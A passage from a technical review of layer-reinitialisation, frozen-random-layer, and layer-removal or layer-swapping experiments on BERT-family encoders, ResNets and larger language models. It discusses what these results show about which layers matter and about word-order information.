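| MNLI | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| QNLI | 78.6 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| QQP | 74.0 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| MRPC (F1) | 80.5 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| STS-B (correlation) | 84.7 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 45.9 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 |
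| RTE, all examples | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 73.1 |

After three epochs, random top layers beat pretrained ones on every task, by 14 points on MNLI. They also made the results more stable, reducing the standard deviation on MNLI from 4.2 to 0.6. Zhang, Wu and colleagues infer that the top layers are "potentially overspecialized to the pre-training objective", meaning that they may have adapted to predicting hidden words, which fine-tuning first has to undo.

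The last two columns weaken that reading. Three epochs on 1,000 examples come to only 96 training steps, and with more steps the standard model nearly catches up. Across the seven 1,000-example tasks, the median gain from reinitialisation falls from 3.2 points to 0.4. The pretrained top layers seem mostly to slow learning. On MNLI and MRPC they may also do some lasting harm, since gains of 1.3 and 2.2 points remain.

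Other encoders gave mixed results. RoBERTa-large improved from 78.2 to 83.5 on RTE, but its standard deviation without reinitialisation was 12.1 points, so the gain probably comes from avoiding a few failed runs. ELECTRA, which is trained to detect replaced words instead of predicting hidden ones, fell from 87.1 to 86.1, and BART fell from 84.1 to 83.5. Overspecialised top layers are therefore not a general property of pretrained models, or at least do not matter equally for all of them.

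The apparently contradictory results of Tamkin and colleagues and of Zhang, Wu and colleagues are both consistent with a network whose last few layers are dispensable and whose middle layers become hard to replace when examples are scarce. Tamkin and colleagues found that small datasets make the later layers more important. Zhang, Wu and colleagues saw gains from reinitialising the top six of 24 layers, but the gains levelled off and eventually shrank when they reinitialised more.

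### Random layers that never learn

In both of these studies, fine-tuning could update the random layers. Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020), in *Reservoir Transformers*, built networks in which some random layers are never trained. They alternated these frozen layers with ordinary ones in the middle of the network and trained the rest from scratch.

Freezing some encoder layers did no obvious harm to translation and sometimes helped. On a German–English task, an eight-layer encoder with two frozen layers reached a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) of 34.80, against 34.59 with all eight trained. On a larger English–German task, a 24-layer encoder with four frozen layers reached 25.11, against 24.69 with all layers trained. In a six-layer encoder, freezing two layers lowered the German–English score slightly, from 34.52 to 34.37.

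Shen and colleagues also pretrained RoBERTa models this way and fine-tuned them on SST-2 and MNLI, keeping the random layers frozen throughout. These models beat ordinary RoBERTa at every depth, but the comparison favours them because it matches models by the number of *trained* layers, so the models with frozen layers are deeper. Shen and colleagues report that the advantage also holds at equal total depth "at least for MT" (machine translation), so it is unclear whether it does for RoBERTa.

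Their probes are more relevant to sequence information. One, which Sinha and colleagues also used, detects whether neighbouring words have been swapped, and guessing gets 50%. Another identifies the sentence's main constituents, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The table compares a 12-layer RoBERTa with a version in which layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 have random, frozen weights.

| Vectors from | Swapped words, all layers trained | Swapped words, some frozen | Constituents, all layers trained | Constituents, some frozen |
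|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| Layer 3 (frozen) | 50.0 | 75.6 | 54.4 | 67.4 |
| Layer 4 | 69.8 | 73.4 | 50.1 | 55.2 |
| Layer 5 (frozen) | 74.8 | 82.3 | 44.8 | 68.7 |
| Layer 7 (frozen) | 79.0 | 84.1 | 40.7 | 70.4 |
| Layer 12 | 87.4 | 84.5 | 64.4 | 64.2 |

The probe for swapped words improves by 15 points between the input and output of layer 3, whose weights are random, so the layer cannot have learned anything about English word order. The information must come from the trained layers below it, and the random layer makes it easier for a simple classifier to read. This is possible because a random non-linear transformation can make categories linearly separable that were not before.

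Shen and colleagues claim that the vectors after the frozen layers outperform ordinary RoBERTa's on all nine of their probing tasks. This holds at layers 3, 5 and 7, but at layer 9 ordinary RoBERTa does better on two tasks and ties on a third. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a layer's probing score as a measure of what that layer's weights have learned.

### Resetting layers after training

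Researchers were overwriting layers to see which ones matter before these BERT studies. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained image classifiers, replaced the weights of one layer and tested the network without further training. They called a layer ambient if replacing its learned weights had little effect, and critical if doing so reduced the classifier to guessing.

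The effect depended heavily on how the weights were replaced. In a small fully connected network that recognises handwritten digits, giving any layer new random weights reduced the network to guessing. Restoring the random weights that a layer had started from badly hurt performance only in the first layer. A layer's starting weights were presumably easier for the rest of the network to work with because it had trained alongside them.

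Networks with residual connections could also tolerate new random weights, perhaps because the incoming signal dominates what a block adds to it. The table shows error rates for two such image networks on an easier dataset (CIFAR-10) and a harder one (ImageNet). The third column gives the average error when one block at a time is reset to its starting weights. In the last two columns, the blocks were random or missing throughout training.

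| Network and dataset | Intact | One block reset | Blocks frozen from the start | Blocks removed from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Resetting a block hurts performance less in the deeper network and more on the harder task. Zhang, Bengio and Singer could reset any one of the "ambient" blocks with little harm, but when they reset all of them at once, performance collapsed in the deeper networks. With a careful choice of blocks, they could reset about half. Similarly, reinitialising any one layer of BERT does little harm, but this does not imply that many layers could be reinitialised together.

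*Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) found a similar result for the early layers of a DistilBERT model fine-tuned to find names in news text. It removed growing fractions of the weights in each of the model's six layers. Removing weights from the earliest layers lowered scores quickly, but the model kept working even after extreme removal from the deepest ones. Errors in an early layer pass through every later one, so part of this difference would arise in any deep network.

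### Removing and swapping layers in larger language models

Most later experiments on large language models change the layers of a trained model and test it without retraining, so they show how much disruption the model tolerates but not what fine-tuning could rebuild.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tested BERT-large and Llama 2, a left-to-right model with 32 layers in its 7-billion-weight version. They left the first and last layers alone and altered a middle stretch of varying length. Skipping a few middle layers lowered scores gradually, whereas skipping one of the earliest layers was catastrophic for Llama 2. Running the middle layers in reverse order did less damage than skipping them, and running them in random order did less still. On average, a random order keeps half of all pairs of layers in their original sequence, while reverse order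 keeps none.

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one was the most harmful change, and soon reduced performance to the level of guessing. The middle layers therefore do different things, even though they seem to read and write similar kinds of vectors. Sun and colleagues also found that most of the changes hurt performance on mathematical and reasoning problems more than on tasks such as completing an everyday story.

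BERT declined gradually when Sun and colleagues randomised its layer order, whereas Tamkin and colleagues found a near-total loss when they shuffled all the layers. The obvious difference is that Sun and colleagues never moved the outermost layers. If those layers must stay in place, both results make sense, and the fully shuffled BERT collapsed more because its first and last layers moved than because its middle layers were reordered. Differences in model size may also contribute, since BERT-large has twice as many layers. Like Tamkin and colleagues, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT after changing it, as GLUE requires, so the model could adapt in both experiments.

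They found that fine-tuning Llama 2 helped after skipping a few layers but did harm after skipping many. They also cite work in which pruned models remained worse at factual questions and long answers even after retraining, losses that a benchmark average can miss.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) swapped layers in ordinary language models and in models that had gained layers in stages during training. Swapping single layers hardly affected either kind, except at the input. With larger blocks, the ordinary model's performance fell quickly, reaching chance when middle blocks of eight layers were swapped. The models grown in stages lost fairly little performance from swaps of up to four layers. Dependence on layer order is thus partly a result of how a model is trained.

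*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) shows that how interchangeable layers appear also depends on the test. One test copies a layer's weights over another's, which removes the second layer's own computation. The other exchanges the two layers, so both still run. Garcia used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each change moved the model's next-word predictions. Copying never changed the predictions less than exchanging did, in line with Sun and colleagues' finding that repeating a layer is worse than reordering layers.

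In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, 98 of the 276 pairs of layers had a divergence below 0.10 in the copying test. Counting from 0, layers 4 and 5 were the most similar, with a divergence of 0.036, while layers 0 and 1 had a divergence of 2.60. Garcia reports that every pair involving the first or last layer scored above 2.0, but also that 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs scored below 0.10. These claims cannot both be true, because the first and last layers each have a neighbour, which leaves at most 21 neighbouring pairs that could score below 0.10. The evidence that the first layer is special is therefore firmer than the evidence about the last.

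When the exchange test was used to choose a layer to delete from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, removing that layer raised perplexity by 2.5%. Choosing by how similar the layers' vectors are led to a different layer, whose removal raised perplexity by 9.6%. With three layers removed, the increases were 10.2% and 24.3%. Choosing by the copying test was several times worse than choosing by the exchange test in Qwen3-8B, but the two did equally well in Llama-3.1-8B.

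These results mostly agree with the BERT experiments. Losing the first layers does a lot of harm, and losing one middle layer usually does little, but losing many does more. Garcia's more recent comparison also supports a point like the one Tamkin and colleagues made about probes, since similarity between vectors was a poor guide to which weights a model can do without. None of these studies reinitialises the upper layers of a large model and then fine-tunes it on samples of different sizes, so it remains open whether large datasets could make up for lost layers there as they did in BERT.

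### What the layer tests can say about word order

Reinitialisation measures which pretrained weights help a network learn a task, but it does not directly measure what the network's vectors encode. None of Tamkin and colleagues' three experiments changes word order.

Of the three tasks, only CoLA shows a collapse in performance when the words of a test sentence are shuffled. It was also the only task on which reinitialising the first layer alone had a clear effect. BERT's first layer may therefore help with word order, for example by linking each token to its neighbours. But it may just as well supply other information that acceptability judgements need, and the paper has no control that would separate these explanations.

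It is just as unclear why the later layers can be reinitialised with little loss. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that probes can tell atypical subjects from objects only after the middle of BERT-base. A model that keeps only three pretrained layers has lost the layers where probes can detect this distinction, yet with plenty of fine-tuning examples it recovers most of BERT's advantage on SST-2 and QNLI. Either those tasks hardly require knowing who did what, as the shuffling experiments suggest, or fine-tuning rebuilds the missing steps.

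Fine-tuning partly reinitialised encoders on PAWS with different numbers of training examples could distinguish these possibilities. PAWS contains sentences whose meaning depends on word order, and bag-of-words models do no better than guessing on it. If three pretrained layers were enough with 49,000 pairs but not with 500, the model would be learning to use word order during fine-tuning. If they were enough with 500, the early layers would already contain most of what PAWS requires.
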